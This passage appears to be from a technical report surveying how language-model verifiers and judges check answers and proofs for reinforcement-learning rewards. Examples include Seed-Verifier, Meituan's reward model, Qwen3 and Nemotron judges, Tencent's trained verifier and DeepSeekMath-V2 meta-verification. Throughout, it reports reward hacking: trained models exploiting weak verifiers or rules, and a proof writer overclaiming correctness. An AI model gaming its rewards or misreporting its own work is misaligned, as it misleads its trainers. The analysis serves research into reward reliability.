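The response and the reference answer both give 0 for the limit. Seed-Verifier rejected the response, but Seed-Thinking-Verifier accepted it. Seed-Thinking-Verifier calculated that the response's formula gives 3 for n = 1 and 9 for n = 2, then showed by substitution that the formula satisfies the recurrence. Since the starting values and the rule both match, the formula must give the same value as the reference for every n.

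The response is correct and arguably better than the reference, which gives a recurrence rather than an explicit formula. A symbolic checker that subtracts one expression from another would have failed because the reference is not a single expression. The verifier in effect had to prove a small theorem. It mistakenly called the response's formula "recursive", but this did not affect the verdict.

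Going by the published percentages, Seed-Verifier made 79 errors on the 456 test cases and Seed-Thinking-Verifier made 3. ByteDance chose these cases because Seed-Verifier could not handle them reliably, so its 82.7% score is not its general accuracy. On training examples, ByteDance reports accuracy above 98% for Seed-Verifier and above 99% for Seed-Thinking-Verifier.

The test favours Seed-Thinking-Verifier, because ByteDance looked for cases that were difficult for Seed-Verifier and did not add cases that were difficult for the thinking version. Two equally good verifiers with different weak spots would get different scores on such a test, though selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 79 errors to 3. The training figures may be too high, because a model does better on examples it has learned from. These figures also suggest that ByteDance fine-tuned Seed-Verifier and did not merely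 prompt it, although the report's description of it mentions only the written principles and the underlying language model.

If Seed-Verifier was wrong on 17% of the hard cases but on less than 2% of all training examples, hard cases made up at most about one example in nine. The two verifiers would have given the same reward for the great majority of responses. One would expect this, since the dataset was over 80% mathematics and ByteDance had edited it to have integer answers where possible.

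ByteDance claims that the thinking version reduces reward hacking, inconsistent verdicts and failures on edge cases. The test set is direct evidence about edge cases and reasonable evidence about consistency, since a verifier that gets 453 of 456 such cases right cannot be inconsistent on many of them. ByteDance offers no experiment on reward hacking. It argues that detailed reasoning makes loopholes harder to exploit, which is plausible, but Gupta and Joshi report that simple patterns have fooled verifiers that generate text.

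ByteDance doesn't report how much more computation the thinking version uses. It may write several paragraphs for every response, while Seed-Verifier needs to generate only a word. Two outside experiments in Gupta and Joshi's survey give some sense of scale. In one, a small verifier with 1.5 billion parameters added 6% to the time for each training step, running only when a rule-based checker rejected a response. In the other, a different combination of rules and a model added 25.7% to training time. A thinking verifier that judges every response would probably add more time than either.

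### Which Seed verifier trained the model?

*Seed1.5-Thinking* doesn't make clear which verifier supplied the rewards. Its data section says that Seed-Verifier evaluated responses to STEM problems during training, and its fine-tuning section also names Seed-Verifier for rejection sampling. But the reward section calls the precise rewards from the thinking version crucial for strong reasoning, which suggests that ByteDance used that version in training.

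ByteDance may have used "Seed-Verifier" loosely for both models, or switched from one to the other partway through. The data section is more specific because it names a verifier and describes what it did, so Seed-Verifier probably scored at least some of the reinforcement learning. If it scored all of it, the model reached 86.7% on AIME 2024 without the more accurate verifier. The published results would then show that the less accurate verifier was good enough to train a strong model, which is nearly the opposite of what the reward section argues.

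The same group's later *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), published in May, covers a model that also works with images. It doesn't settle the matter because the model's STEM verifier is a program, which converts the predicted answer into a SymPy expression and matches it against the reference. To keep the verifier accurate, ByteDance removed prompts that contained several questions or had complex phrases as reference answers. This filter would have removed the two-part question about sequences.

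The two reports describe different ways of getting reliable rewards. One is to use more compute on each verdict and keep the questions that are hard to check. The other is to use a program that needs little compute and discard those questions. A month after arguing for a thinking verifier, ByteDance chose the program for this part of its image training. It had collected over a million problems with images, so it could presumably do without the ones that were hard to check.

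### LongCat-Flash-Thinking's three-way comparison

Meituan's verifier, which it calls a generative reward model, judged answers to all the STEM questions in reinforcement learning. Meituan compared it with a version that outputs True or False directly and with a rule-based checker, which Moonshot AI and ByteDance did not include in their comparisons.

The error rates were 19.1% for the rules, 6.0% for the direct version and 1.2% for the version that reasons. In a group of 16 responses like those in the test, that would mean an average of about 3.1, 1.0 and 0.2 wrong rewards. Replacing the rules with a language model cut the error rate by 13.1 percentage points, and adding reasoning cut it by another 4.8, which was four-fifths of the remaining errors.

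The rules' score depends heavily on the test's mix of subjects and proportion of right responses, neither of which Meituan gives. Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers, so they score higher on a set with many wrong responses. If half of Meituan's test responses were right and the rules erred only by rejecting right answers, they rejected 38% of them. That would be high for mathematics but not for science, since Gupta and Joshi cite results in which rule-based checkers accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general-science questions.

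Meituan also values the written reasoning because it shows why the verifier reached a verdict, which helps the team find and fix its mistakes. DeepSeek had considered retraining a reward model a drawback, but Meituan expects to keep revising its verifier. It does not report how many times it revised the verifier or how much accuracy improved.

Like the Kimi Team, Meituan removed multiple-choice and true/false questions from its STEM data, and it also removed questions with several parts. It then had a fine-tuned model answer each remaining question several times and kept the questions with a balanced mix of right and wrong responses. If Meituan drew its test cases from this filtered data, the 98.8% accuracy may describe a somewhat easier task than judging answers to STEM questions in general.

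### Reasoning or training?

Each of these comparisons either changes more than one thing at a time or leaves out the details needed to tell whether it does. *Generative Verifiers* (2024), published before any of the three reports, comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. It trains a language model to judge a solution by predicting "Yes" or "No", and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. A second version writes out its reasoning before judging. At test time, it does this several times for each solution and averages the probabilities of "Yes" to get the final score.

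The verifier in that work picked the best of several candidate solutions. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, a reasoning verifier with 9 billion parameters raised the share of problems solved by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro from 73% to 93.4%. The reasoning version generally did better than the direct one, but part of its advantage came from averaging over several attempts at judging each solution. A developer that has to score every response in reinforcement learning may not want to run the verifier that many times. These verifiers had no reference answer, so they had to judge the mathematics itself. Reasoning may help less when the task is only to compare two answers, unless the comparison is itself a mathematics problem, as with the recurrence.

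It is also unclear whether developers need to train a special verifier. Moonshot AI, ByteDance and Meituan did not compare their trained verifiers with an existing reasoning model that they had only prompted. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* made such a comparison in 2026 and favoured a general-purpose model over fine-tuned verifiers for training on its own collection of problems. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b reached 95.24% agreement on the paper's verifier test. This is lower than the three companies' figures, but the test is different, so it doesn't show that their verifiers were better.

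A verifier can also reach the right verdict for bad reasons. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company StepFun, describes an attempt to prevent this. StepFun trained a generative reward model to reason about which of two responses was better, and used a second verifier, MetaRM, to check the reasoning. When the reward model chose the right response through flawed logic, MetaRM reduced its reward. Over 200 steps of reinforcement learning, models trained with the MetaRM version scored 0.5% to 3% higher on every benchmark than those trained without it. StepFun used this reward model for tasks without checkable answers, where a persuasive but mistaken rationale is probably a bigger danger than it is when comparing two formulas. Even so, the result suggests that the accuracy of a verifier's verdicts doesn't capture everything about the verifier that affects training.

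### From test accuracy to training

None of the three developers reports false positives and false negatives separately, and the difference matters most on hard questions. Suppose a verifier is 98.8% accurate on a test in which half the responses are right. If all its errors are false negatives, it rejects 2.4% of right responses and never rewards a wrong one. If they are all false positives, it accepts 2.4% of wrong responses. On a question that the model being trained answers correctly once in 100 attempts, the verifier would then accept about 2.4 wrong responses for every right one, so about 70% of the positive rewards would go to wrong responses.

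A common way of saving computation can make this worse. ByteDance and Meituan both discard a question during training when all its responses get the same verdict, because it provides no useful update. A perfect verifier would reject every response to a question the model cannot solve, so that question would always be discarded. But if a verifier accepts 1% of wrong responses, and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one response in about 15% of groups of 16 wrong responses. Those groups stay in training even though every positive reward in them is wrong.

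Gupta and Joshi combine the two kinds of error in a quantity called J:

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

Here ρ⁺ is the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, and ρ⁻ is the share of right responses that it rejects. J is the average reward for a right response minus the average reward for a wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that ignores the response. If the Kimi Team's Classic RM made both kinds of error at a rate of 15.6%, its J would be about 0.69, compared with 0.97 for the chain-of-thought version.

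If the errors were random, a J of 0.69 would mostly slow learning, though with a limited training budget that can also make the final model worse. The type of error matters too, since Gupta and Joshi cite code-generation experiments in which false positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J. They also cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left a model worse than when it started, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The Classic RM's 84.4% falls between these figures. The tests differ too much to treat either figure as a threshold, but the Kimi Team had good reason to want a more accurate verifier.

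Accuracy is much less informative about errors that the model being trained can learn to cause. Suppose a certain phrase always makes the verifier accept a wrong answer, and one response in 1,000 contains it when training begins. The phrase adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the verifier's error rate, and a random sample of 456 responses would probably not include it. But training reinforces whatever earns a reward, so a phrase too rare to show up in the test could become common.

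ByteDance's hard cases don't solve this problem, because they were selected for exposing weaknesses in Seed-Verifier, whereas a model trained against Seed-Thinking-Verifier will be rewarded for exploiting that verifier's own weaknesses. To test for those, humans would need to check responses that Seed-Thinking-Verifier accepted late in a training run that used it. Moonshot AI and Meituan don't say whether their test responses came from a training run or, if they did, from what stage.

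Some evidence suggests that a verifier's accuracy changes as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites a study of a verifier without reference answers, which correctly rejected 68% of wrong solutions from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. A reference answer should help a great deal, because even a persuasive solution has to match it, and the survey treats a similar decline in reference-matching verifiers as a hypothesis. The survey also gives an example in which a more accurate verifier improved training only slightly. A learned verifier called xVerify was far more accurate than the rule-based Math-Verify at classifying answers, but using it as the reward improved results by only 0.8 points. Gupta and Joshi recommend that developers report false-positive and false-negative rates separately, measured on the model's own responses at the start and end of training. Moonshot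 AI, ByteDance and Meituan published neither measurement.

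## Which reports used a general-purpose model to compare answers with a reference?

Alibaba's Qwen team and the American chip company NVIDIA prompted existing chat models to check answers, giving the model a reference answer and asking whether the response agreed with it. Moonshot AI, ByteDance and Meituan each trained a model for this task instead. Prompting an existing model requires no labelled verdicts or separate training run for the judge, and it lets a developer train on questions whose answers are sentences or paragraphs. Neither Alibaba nor NVIDIA gives an error rate where it describes its judges, so the best evidence on how well the method works comes from a separate experiment at the Chinese technology company Tencent.

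### Qwen3

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open models with up to 235 billion parameters. The Qwen team trained the two largest in four stages: fine-tuning on worked examples, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, more fine-tuning so that the model could answer with or without a chain of thought, and reinforcement learning on general tasks. The second stage is the most relevant to reasoning, but the team describes its graders in detail only for the fourth.

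For the reasoning stage, the team collected 3,995 "query-verifier pairs" but doesn't define "verifier". In the fine-tuning stage before this one, it had paired every problem with either a reference answer or a set of code tests, so a "verifier" is probably one of those two, plus a program to apply it. The team also writes that rule-based rewards were "widely used" in the reasoning stage, which supports this reading but doesn't rule out that a language model checked some of the answers.

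The set is about a twentieth the size of the one DeepSeek used for R1. A team that needs so few problems can keep only those that a program can check. The largest model's score on AIME 2024 still rose from 70.1% to 85.1% over 170 training steps. This weakens the argument, at least for competition mathematics, that a developer needs a language-model judge to have enough problems to train on.

A language model did help choose the problems for the first fine-tuning stage. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an older chat model with 72 billion parameters, removed queries that would be hard to verify, such as those with several sub-questions and those asking for general writing. The team also dropped queries the model could answer correctly without reasoning first, much as the Kimi Team dropped questions that a model could guess. QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen reasoning model, attempted the remaining queries several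 times. When it consistently failed, human annotators assessed its responses, which catches cases where the model was right and the stored answer or the checker was wrong.

In the general stage, the team used three kinds of reward across more than 20 tasks. Rules scored qualities such as instruction following and format. For other tasks, the team gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a reference answer and prompted it to score the response against it. When there was no reference answer, a scalar reward model trained on human preferences scored the response. The team doesn't say which tasks used the reference-based judge, or whether it gave a yes-or-no verdict or a score on a scale.

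The Qwen team says it used this judge because it handles varied tasks without strict formatting and avoids the false negatives that purely rule-based rewards can produce. The team says it used rules because well-designed ones are highly precise, which prevents reward hacking. It doesn't discuss how often the judge accepted wrong answers.

The March 2025 announcement of QwQ-32B was less specific than the later report, which at least names the judge and says that it received a reference answer. Qwen wrote that it used "an accuracy verifier for math problems" and a server that ran code against tests, "rather than relying on traditional reward models". An accuracy verifier could be a program or a language model. The DeepLearning.AI article *Compact Reasoning* describes a second stage of training for instruction following, tool use and human preferences, with rewards from an unspecified reward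 model and some rule-based verifiers.

The Qwen3 team trained the six smaller models to imitate one of the two largest. This training took about a tenth of the computing time of the four-stage process. The judge's rewards therefore affected them only indirectly, but any behavior the larger models learned from those rewards could still pass to the smaller models.

### Llama-Nemotron

NVIDIA used a chat model to compare answers with a reference in the reasoning stage itself. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes three reasoning models, Nano, Super and Ultra, which NVIDIA first fine-tuned on examples from stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1. NVIDIA expected that a model trained only on such examples could approach its teacher but not surpass it, so it added reinforcement learning on scientific reasoning for Ultra, the largest of the three, with 253 billion parameters. Its preliminary experiments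 suggested that training on the stronger models' examples worked better for the smaller models.

Each science question came with a reference answer that could be "a number, a sentence, or a paragraph". In each round, Ultra wrote 16 responses to each of 72 questions, and Meta's chat model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct judged whether each of the 1,152 responses matched its reference. NVIDIA also used a format reward like DeepSeek's. NVIDIA doesn't include the judge's prompt with this description or say whether the judge saw the whole response or only the final answer.

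For R1, DeepSeek limited its science questions to multiple choice. NVIDIA kept free-form answers and accepted less certain verdicts on them. Ultra later beat DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions. Scoring that test doesn't require a model to judge free-form answers, so the result is good evidence that the Llama judge's verdicts were accurate enough to be useful. NVIDIA didn't train a second copy of Ultra with rules or a better judge, so it is unclear how much the judge's errors reduced Ultra's performance.

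Those errors may have been more common in the training data than in a random sample of science questions. NVIDIA had Super answer each question eight times and discarded the questions it got right at least 75% of the time. NVIDIA doesn't specify whether Llama also judged those attempts. If it did, and it rejected three of eight correct answers to a question because of their wording, the pass rate would be 62.5% and the question would stay, while an equally easy question that Llama graded correctly would be discarded.

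NVIDIA also moved from easier questions to harder ones during training, and it mentions no lower limit on the pass rate. A question with a wrong reference answer would look like one of the hardest, so it would mostly appear late in training. Any developer that selects for difficulty with an imperfect checker has this problem, but it is worse when the checker makes more mistakes.

### Nemotron 3

NVIDIA used judges for more purposes in its later Nemotron 3 models, though it is less clear whether it used them for reasoning rewards. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a 30-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on many kinds of task at once. The training tasks included about 121,000 competition mathematics problems, 22,000 programming problems and 135,000 multiple-choice questions, mainly in science. The list gives no details of how NVIDIA checked the mathematics.

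NVIDIA had also converted multiple-choice science questions into open-ended ones. It released sets in both formats and describes both as fully integrated into its reinforcement learning pipeline. For the open-ended set, it refers to a language-model judge in NeMo Gym, its open-source library of training tasks. However, its list of the tasks Nano trained on includes the multiple-choice questions but not the open-ended ones. NVIDIA had built a learned verifier for free-form science answers, but may not have used it to train Nano.

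According to NVIDIA's *llm as judge*, part of the library's documentation, this verifier compares two answers and ends with one of two fixed labels, meaning equal or not equal. It can then repeat the comparison with the reference and the response swapped, because a judge may favour a text for its position. NVIDIA recommends a fixed program for exact matches, multiple-choice questions and executable tests, and a judge for deciding whether two answers mean the same thing. It warns that judges add delay and cost and can give inconsistent verdicts.

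The sample configuration for this verifier has the model in training judge its own answers, although NVIDIA says production systems typically use a separate judge. With the sample configuration, a model that hasn't learned that paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug would mark one wrong when the other is the reference, and would never receive a reward that could correct the mistake.

The documentation also covers calls to the judge that time out or fail under heavy load. If the training program records a zero for such a call, a correct response loses its reward, just as it would after a mistaken verdict. NVIDIA now advises developers to set these cases aside rather than score them. Accuracy figures like those from Moonshot AI and ByteDance probably wouldn't capture these failures, since they measure the verdicts that a verifier returns.

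NVIDIA does say that a language model graded Nano's responses on one set of reinforcement learning tasks. These were 12,000 questions about long inputs, each requiring information from at least five documents. A reasoning version of Qwen3-235B-A22B wrote the questions and answers, and a non-reasoning version of the same model judged Nano's responses. The judge was much larger than Nano, which should have helped. But it was closely related to the model that wrote the answers, so it was unlikely to notice errors in them.

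*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a judge that compares answers with each other, without a reference. To make fine-tuning data about long documents, NVIDIA generated eight responses to each question and grouped those whose answers agreed, using either exact matching or a language model as the judge. It then took the response with the shortest reasoning from the largest group, so the most common answer in effect became the reference. If the judge treats two wordings of the same answer as different, it can split the true majority and cause a wrong answer to be selected.

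NVIDIA used a judge model to select much of the reasoning data for Nemotron 3 Ultra, the largest of these models at 550 billion parameters. According to the *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra Technical Report*, the company trained specialised "teacher" models and then trained Ultra to match them. For the science and mathematics teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote four solutions to each science problem, or 16 for the harder ones, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b graded them. gpt-oss-120b also checked solutions to 95,164 mathematics problems against their reference answers, and NVIDIA kept the 545,431 solutions it accepted. Science made up 58.75% of the 40 billion tokens in the teacher's fine-tuning data.

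NVIDIA doesn't report how accurately gpt-oss-120b judged DeepSeek's solutions. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* reports 95.24% agreement for the model, which suggests an error rate of about 5%. That would do limited harm here. If 80% of DeepSeek's solutions were right, and the judge misjudged 5% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones, only about 1.3% of the solutions that NVIDIA kept would be wrong. The same error rate would do far more damage in a reward for questions that a model rarely gets right.

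NVIDIA says less about the rewards. It lists mathematics, science and long-document questions among the tasks in Ultra's main round of reinforcement learning, but does not name their grader there. The science and mathematics teacher was also trained with reinforcement learning, focused on subjects such as humanities and sociology because the model was already strong in the sciences. Free-form answers in those subjects would be hard to check with rules, so NVIDIA must have used either a language-model judge or multiple-choice questions.

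In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA used Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI, to produce examples of using software tools to answer questions about videos. A program compared structured answers with the references. Kimi K2.6 itself compared free-form answers with the references, without the video as input, and NVIDIA kept these examples only if the model's reported confidence that the two answers were equivalent was at least 90%. The final set had 14,169 examples.

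The high threshold suits data selection, where discarding some correct answers does little harm, but it depends on the judge's confidence reflecting how likely it is to be right, which NVIDIA doesn't test. Withholding the video probably helps too, because the judge has to rely on the reference. If Kimi K2.6 could see the video while judging, it might misread a scene the same way it did when answering and accept its own wrong answer.

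### Replacing a large prompted judge with a small trained one

Running a 70-billion-parameter judge on every response takes a lot of compute. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) at Tencent and Soochow University tested whether a verifier a tenth of that size could do the same work after some training. They used two large sets of Chinese exam questions, translated into English. One covers school mathematics. The other contains multiple-choice questions, with the wrong options removed, from at least 48 college subjects, including medicine, law and economics.

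These answers are much harder to match by rule than the ones in common mathematics datasets. In the high-school part of the mathematics test set, the average reference answer is 53.9 words long, compared with 1.3 words in MATH, a standard set of competition problems. The researchers found that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems and 45.4% of the multi-subject questions had a single numerical answer that rules could verify.

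Su and colleagues trained their verifier by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 160,000 verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They collected these verdicts by using the larger model as the judge while they ran reinforcement learning on a separate model, Qwen2.5-7B, with 40,000 questions and four responses to each. No human labelled the examples, and the set was a fifth the size of the one that Moonshot AI used to train each of its reward models. Because the responses came from a model that was changing as it trained, they included the kinds of odd formatting that a verifier has to handle in practice.

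The judge's prompt contained the question, the reference answer and the last line of the response. The judge was to output YES if the last line matched the reference and NO if it didn't or if the solution was unclear or incomplete. It wrote no reasoning, unlike the verifiers that Moonshot AI, ByteDance and Meituan preferred. Showing it only the last line saves computation and hides any persuasive material in the chain of thought. However, a response that gave the correct answer and then ended with a closing remark would be marked wrong.

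The researchers then trained new copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from each set, with rewards from rules, the 72B judge or the small verifier. They used three reinforcement learning algorithms, all of which, like GRPO, make better-than-average responses more likely. The table gives the share of test questions that the resulting models answered correctly when the reward was either 1 or 0.

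| Algorithm | Test questions | Rules | Prompted 72B judge | Trained 7B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Mathematics | 57.2% | 62.7% | 62.5% |
| REINFORCE | Multi-subject | 24.2% | 26.6% | 27.3% |
| REINFORCE++ | Mathematics | 56.5% | 61.6% | 62.0% |
| REINFORCE++ | Multi-subject | 25.0% | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| RLOO | Mathematics | 58.5% | 61.6% | 63.0% |
| RLOO | Multi-subject | 26.3% | 28.4% | 28.1% |

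The small verifier did better than the 72B judge in three of the six comparisons and worse in the other three, mostly by margins that could be due to chance. So a small trained verifier can replace a large prompted one, at least for a 7B model learning from questions like these. The small verifier does need its training, however. When the researchers used a 7B model without special training as the judge, the model it trained scored 58.8% in mathematics, closer to the results with rules than to the 62.7% with the 72B judge.

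The comparison with rules is less fair than it appears in the table. The rule checked whether the reference answer appeared in the response, so a 50-word reference would almost never match. A response that listed several possible answers could also pass. The rule-based checkers that Mistral and Xiaomi used are much better, although they would also be unreliable on answers several sentences long.

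When the researchers increased the training set from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, the model trained with the small verifier improved from 63.4% to 65.0% in mathematics and from 30.8% to 35.0% on the multi-subject questions. The model trained with the rule rose from 58.2% to 63.1% in mathematics at 60,000 questions, close to the other model's 63.6% at that point, and then fell to 51.7%. Its multi-subject score fell from 26.2% to 16.9%. The researchers take this as evidence that model-based rewards scale better. It could also mean that the model had learned to exploit this particular rule, and a stricter one might not have led to the same decline.

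They also tried a "soft" reward, equal to the probability that the judge assigned to a positive verdict. In mathematics this made little difference, presumably because the judge was almost always confident. On the multi-subject questions, it raised the score with the small verifier from 27.3% to 31.2% under REINFORCE and from 28.1% to 30.0% under RLOO, but made no difference under REINFORCE++. A soft version of the rule, based on the share of words that the answer and the reference had in common, did badly. Under REINFORCE, the model trained with it scored 41.7% in mathematics, down from 43.4% before training.

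The experiment's main weakness is that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also graded the final tests. It had supplied the rewards for one set of models and was used to train the verifier that supplied rewards for another. Both sets could therefore have learned to write wrong answers that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct tends to accept, which would have raised their test scores. The models trained with rule-based rewards could not have learned this from their rewards.

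To check the grader, the researchers compared its verdicts with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, using Cohen's kappa. This statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa was above 0.86 for mathematics and above 0.88 for the multi-subject questions. If each judge accepted half of the responses, a kappa of 0.86 would mean they disagreed on 7% of them. That is good agreement, but 7% is still large compared with a difference of one or two points between two training methods. Kappa also can't reveal mistakes that both judges make.

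Shared mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole advantage over rules. On NaturalReasoning and WebInstruct, two other question sets not used to train the verifier, models trained with it scored about 10 points higher than those trained with the rule. Shared mistakes probably don't explain the close match between the small verifier and the 72B judge either, because the grader should favour models trained with either one. If anything, it should favour the models it had rewarded directly.

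### When the judge is weaker than the model it grades

Prompting an existing model is convenient, but the best judge available may be weaker than the model it grades. The recipes from Qwen and NVIDIA vary widely in how strong the judge is relative to that model.

| Report | Source of the responses | Judge | Use of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | Qwen3, up to 235 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Reward for general tasks |
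| *Llama-Nemotron* | Ultra, 253 billion parameters | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Reward for science questions |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | Nano, 30 billion parameters | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 | Reward for long-document questions |
| *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra Technical Report* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | gpt-oss-120b | Selection of fine-tuning data |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K2.6 | Selection of fine-tuning data |

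The mismatch between the judge and the model it graded is clearest in Llama-Nemotron. The judge, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, was an ordinary chat model that does not reason at length before answering, while Ultra was a reasoning model more than three times its size. The judge could not have answered many of the questions it was grading, but it had a reference answer, and recognising that two answers agree is usually much easier than producing either.

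The Tencent experiment supports this. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, answered 47.4% of the mathematics questions correctly, but a 7B model trained on its verdicts reached 62.7%. On the multi-subject questions, the judge scored 22.6% and the model trained on its verdicts 26.6%. The second result is weaker evidence, because fine-tuning the 7B model on the reference answers alone raised its score to 23.1%, already above the judge's. Part of that gain must have come from learning how these exams phrase their answers. In mathematics, the same fine-tuning reached only 45.7%, below the judge's score, so training on the judge's verdicts seems to have made the 7B model better than the judge at answering those questions.

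This advantage shrinks as the answers get longer and more technical. Comparing two numbers doesn't require understanding the question, but comparing two paragraphs about a reaction mechanism requires some chemistry. The judge must also determine whether an extra claim is a harmless detail or an error. The recurrence that ByteDance's Seed-Verifier failed on shows that checking even a short answer can require a proof. A stronger model is more likely to write correct answers in forms that its judge doesn't recognise, and GRPO would then train it to avoid those forms.

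NVIDIA saw a related problem when it trained Nemotron 3 Ultra for chat. Larger and more capable models increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, particularly when the reward model was smaller or less capable. Reward models that reason before scoring reduced the problem but did not remove it, so NVIDIA built a new one from Ultra itself. That reward model scored general quality without a reference answer, so this case is only loosely comparable to answer checking. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a judge good enough for one generation of models will be good enough for the next.

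Developers have to weigh that risk against the questions they would lose by relying on rules. According to Tencent's figures, a developer that kept only questions with single-number answers would lose about 40% of the school mathematics problems and 55% of the multi-subject questions. This may not matter much for mathematics, since Qwen3 improved a great deal with fewer than 4,000 problems. It matters more in medicine, law and most of the sciences, where the alternative is multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer correctly by guessing. In those fields, a judge that is wrong on a few per cent of answers could well give a better reward than a perfect checker on four-option questions.

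## How are proofs and other answers without a short reference verified?

To grade a proof, a verifier has to follow the argument, because it has nothing useful to match against a reference. Suppose a question asks for a proof that 2^19 − 1 is prime. Every response, sound or not, ends by stating that it is, so a verifier that matched the last line would accept them all. Storing a full proof as the reference doesn't help much, because valid proofs can have little in common. One proof could divide 2^19 − 1, or 524287, by each of the 128 primes below its square root. Another could first show that any prime factor must be one more than a multiple of 38, which leaves only six of those primes to try: 191, 229, 419, 457, 571 and 647.

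DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 left proofs out of reinforcement learning because of this difficulty. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek trained a proof verifier and used its scores to reward a model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. They had found that models trained only on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and frequently judged proofs with obvious logical flaws to be valid.

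### A verifier trained on expert scores

The verifier receives the problem, the proof and a set of marking criteria, but no reference solution. Shao and colleagues argue that people can find faults in a proof without one, and that a verifier for open problems will have to do the same. It writes an analysis of the proof's faults and then gives one of three scores:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
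- 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap

Suppose the second proof above tests five of the six candidates but omits 647. The conclusion is still true and the missing step is one line of arithmetic, so 0.5 seems right, although a strict grader could call the omission severe and give 0. Under the criteria, a proof also can't get full marks if it cites a published result without proving it. Otherwise a model could get full marks by citing a theorem that settles the whole problem, or by inventing one.

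DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a competition mathematics website, favouring olympiads, team selection tests and problems from after 2010 that explicitly ask for a proof. A version of its reasoning model wrote the proofs. The first attempts were short and error-prone, so DeepSeek had the model revise them over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a random sample of the proofs to produce labelled examples, but the paper doesn't report how many.

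DeepSeek trained the verifier by reinforcement learning on these scores. If the experts gave a proof the score s and the verifier gives it s′, the verifier's reward is

R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

R_format is 1 if the response contains an analysis and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise. If the experts scored a proof 0, a verifier that scores it 0.5 receives a reward of 0.5, and one that scores it 1 receives 0.

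This formula penalises leniency and harshness equally, even though false positives are the costlier error when a verifier rewards attempts at hard problems.

### A second model to check the faults

Under this reward, the verifier can earn full marks for a correct score even if its justification is made up. It could give the incomplete proof 0.5, wrongly claim that prime factors need not be one more than a multiple of 38, and never mention 647. This analysis would mislead anyone using it to repair the proof.

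DeepSeek's remedy is "meta-verification", in which a second model reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, and judges whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses on the same scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, and DeepSeek trained the second model to predict those grades. It then retrained the verifier with the reward

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

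where R_meta is the second model's grade. Because the terms multiply, a correct score with a worthless analysis now earns nothing. DeepSeek also trained the new verifier on the experts' grades for analyses, so a single model can do both jobs.

Meta-verification raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier, without changing the accuracy of the verifier's scores. Because the verifier had just been trained to satisfy the meta-verifier, some of the gain could come from fitting its scoring rather than from better analysis. Grades from the experts would have been stronger evidence. The MetaRM in *Step 3.5 Flash*, which penalises correct verdicts that rest on flawed logic, gives some independent support to the idea of checking a verifier's reasoning as well as its verdicts.

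### Rewarding the writer for admitting faults

DeepSeek first rewarded the proof writer with the verifier's score alone. When it asked this model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the model tended to declare the proof correct even where the verifier easily found faults. DeepSeek therefore made the self-assessment part of the task. The writer produces a proof and then an analysis of it, in the same format that the verifier uses, and earns

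R = R_format × (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z), where R_Z = R_score(s′, s) × R_meta

R_Y is the verifier's score s for the proof. R_Z is high if the writer's own score s′ is close to s and the writer's analysis also gets a high meta-verification grade. The table gives the writer's maximum reward in each case.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Writer's own score | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
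| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A failed proof earns up to 0.24 if the writer reports the failure, and nothing if it claims success. A correct proof earns far more, so the best strategy is to find faults and fix them before finishing. DeepSeek tells the writer this in its prompt, which also includes the full marking criteria.

The reward treats honesty as agreement with the verifier. Suppose the verifier overlooks the missing check of 647 and gives the proof a score of 1. A model that claims its proof is complete can earn 1.00, but one that points out the gap and gives itself 0.5 can earn at most 0.88. The reward therefore trains the model to admit faults the verifier detects, and slightly discourages it from mentioning faults the verifier misses.

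### Renewing the verifier without human labels

As the writer improves, its errors become subtler, and the verifier needs new labelled proofs to keep up. Human scoring gets slower as the problems get harder, so DeepSeek developed an automatic procedure:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
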